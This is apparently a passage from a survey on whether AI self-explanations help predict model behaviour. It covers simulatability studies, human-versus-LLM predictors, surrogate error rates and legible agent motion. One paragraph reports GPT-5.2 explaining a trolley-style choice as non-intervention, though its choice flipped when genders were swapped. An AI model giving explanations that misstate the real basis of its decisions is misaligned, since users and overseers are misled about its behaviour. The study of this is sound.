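This normalised simulatability gain (NSG) works like the RevengeBench score, which is the share of the initial distance that a reconstruction removes.

The self-explanations of all 18 models helped predict their answers, with normalised gains of 11–37%. These gains are well short of perfect, and randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91%, compared with 35% using its self-explanations.

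Some explanations were badly misleading. In a closer analysis of ten models, all five predictors were wrong in 6–15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved.

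Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage was small. The other model's explanations achieved 88–95% of the gain, depending on the model family, so most of the benefit came from information that a capable outsider could supply.

### Why other studies found less

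Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested self-explanations, but included people as predictors. They asked older models general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning, then altered the questions, for example by replacing "all" with "some". Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of a model's behaviour that come from outside the model. They looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error almost disappeared. A language-model agent then had to predict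 whether such edits would change the behaviour, with or without tools that describe the studied model's internal activations in words.

| Study | Source of the explanation | Predictor | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | The target itself | Five language models | 4–11 points |
| Hong and Roth | The target itself | A weaker language model | About 31 points |
| Hong and Roth | The target itself | A stronger language model | About 15 points |
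| Hong and Roth | The target itself | 28 people | 2 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Tools that read the target's activations | A language model with the full conversation | None |

These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. The self-explanations were written for the user, while the tools in the last row produced notes on what the target's activations seemed to represent. Those notes often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's notes described the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. The agent could also read the whole conversation, so the tools had to improve on a well-informed guess.

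The kind of change matters as well. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a reasonable explanation is likely to mention the patient's age and cholesterol, which are in the question, but much less likely to mention that the names of two parameters misled the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar contrast from Hase and Potts, whose method for training models to explain themselves gained 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

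The most worrying result in the table is the human one. People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and may well be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. These figures mostly show that explanations make people feel able to anticipate the model, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help them do it. In some cases, people guessed correctly and then changed their minds because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's answer.

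The language models gained far more than the people did, so they are poor substitutes for human participants. On questions both answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

Using language models as the predictors has another problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They chose the test cases so that the classifier was right in half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct profession would therefore score 50%.

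Without examples or explanations, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets. They could apparently predict many of the classifier's mistakes by doing the task themselves. Explanations added little, and their quality made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "professor" and "faculty", but their average scores were the same.

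Hiding the category names stops the language models from doing the task directly, but it creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues tried a useless explanation that only revealed which hidden category was which, and it beat every real method. They caution that their results don't prove that the language models ignore explanations.

This problem is most serious for studies that report accuracy with explanations but not without them. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy without explanations, so a predictor that ignored the explanation would show no gain. The shortcut could also make explanations look less useful than they are, if a predictor relies on its own judgement when the explanation would have helped. These results don't show whether people would use the explanation, which is why the lack of large human studies matters so much.

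### Showing the error with the explanation

A readable surrogate can make people confident about an agent in situations where the surrogate is wrong. The rule "B yields when A is near and B is unloaded" is easy to remember but leaves out the three dashes. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail rules misled law students in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. People get by with rough ideas of what other people, pets and robots are thinking. This argument is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, such as when a worker wants to know which aisle B will probably use. It is weak when an engineer is looking for rare faults, because those are what a rough explanation is most likely to leave out.

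A better reply is to show the surrogate's errors with the explanation. The system could tell the engineer: "B yields when A is near and B is unloaded. This was right in 27 of 30 encounters, and B's battery was low in the other three." The count shows that the engineer shouldn't rely on the rule completely, and the exceptions suggest what to investigate. A system that explains only the decisions its tree got right should at least report how many it left out.

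An error rate from the log can still mislead if conditions change. It is also harder to provide for a language model's self-explanations. A user might learn that about 7% of these explanations are badly misleading without knowing whether the one on the screen is. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and Roth gave participants an error rate, so their studies can't show whether it would have made people's confidence more realistic.

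### Agents that are easier to read

Designers can make an agent's behaviour easier to interpret as it happens, instead of explaining it afterwards. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. For example, if a robot arm reaches straight for one of two cups standing side by side, its motion is predictable, but a person can't tell which cup it is reaching for until late in the movement. Swinging wide towards the outer side of that cup is less efficient but makes the goal clear earlier.

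Legible behaviour reverses inverse planning. The agent works out what an observer would infer from each possible action, and takes this into account when it chooses. A simple way to write this is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \Big[\, Q_g(s,a) + \lambda \log P(g \mid s,a) \Big]$$

where $g$ is the agent's real goal or intention, $Q_g(s,a)$ is what the action is worth to the agent, and $P(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the observer gives to $g$ after seeing the action. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the agent will give up in order to be understood.

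Suppose B intends to yield and can brake either early or late. A believes that B yields in 90% of such encounters, brakes early in 60% of the encounters where it yields, and slows down early in 5% of those where it goes. If B brakes early, it loses a moment, but A's estimate that B will yield rises from 90% to 99%. With the rewards from the previous section, A should drive on if the chance that B goes is below 4.8%, so it drives on without stopping. If B leaves its braking until late, the estimate falls to 79%, so A waits and both robots end up standing still.

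To do this, B needs a model of its observer. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, build one by treating the observer as a mirror of the agent. The agent uses this model to choose actions that reveal its intentions and to decide what to explain. It then doesn't have to learn about each observer from scratch, but real observers may know less than the agent does. For example, B might assume that everyone understands its amber light. A new worker who thinks the light means B is about to stop would then step out in front of B when it is most likely to go.
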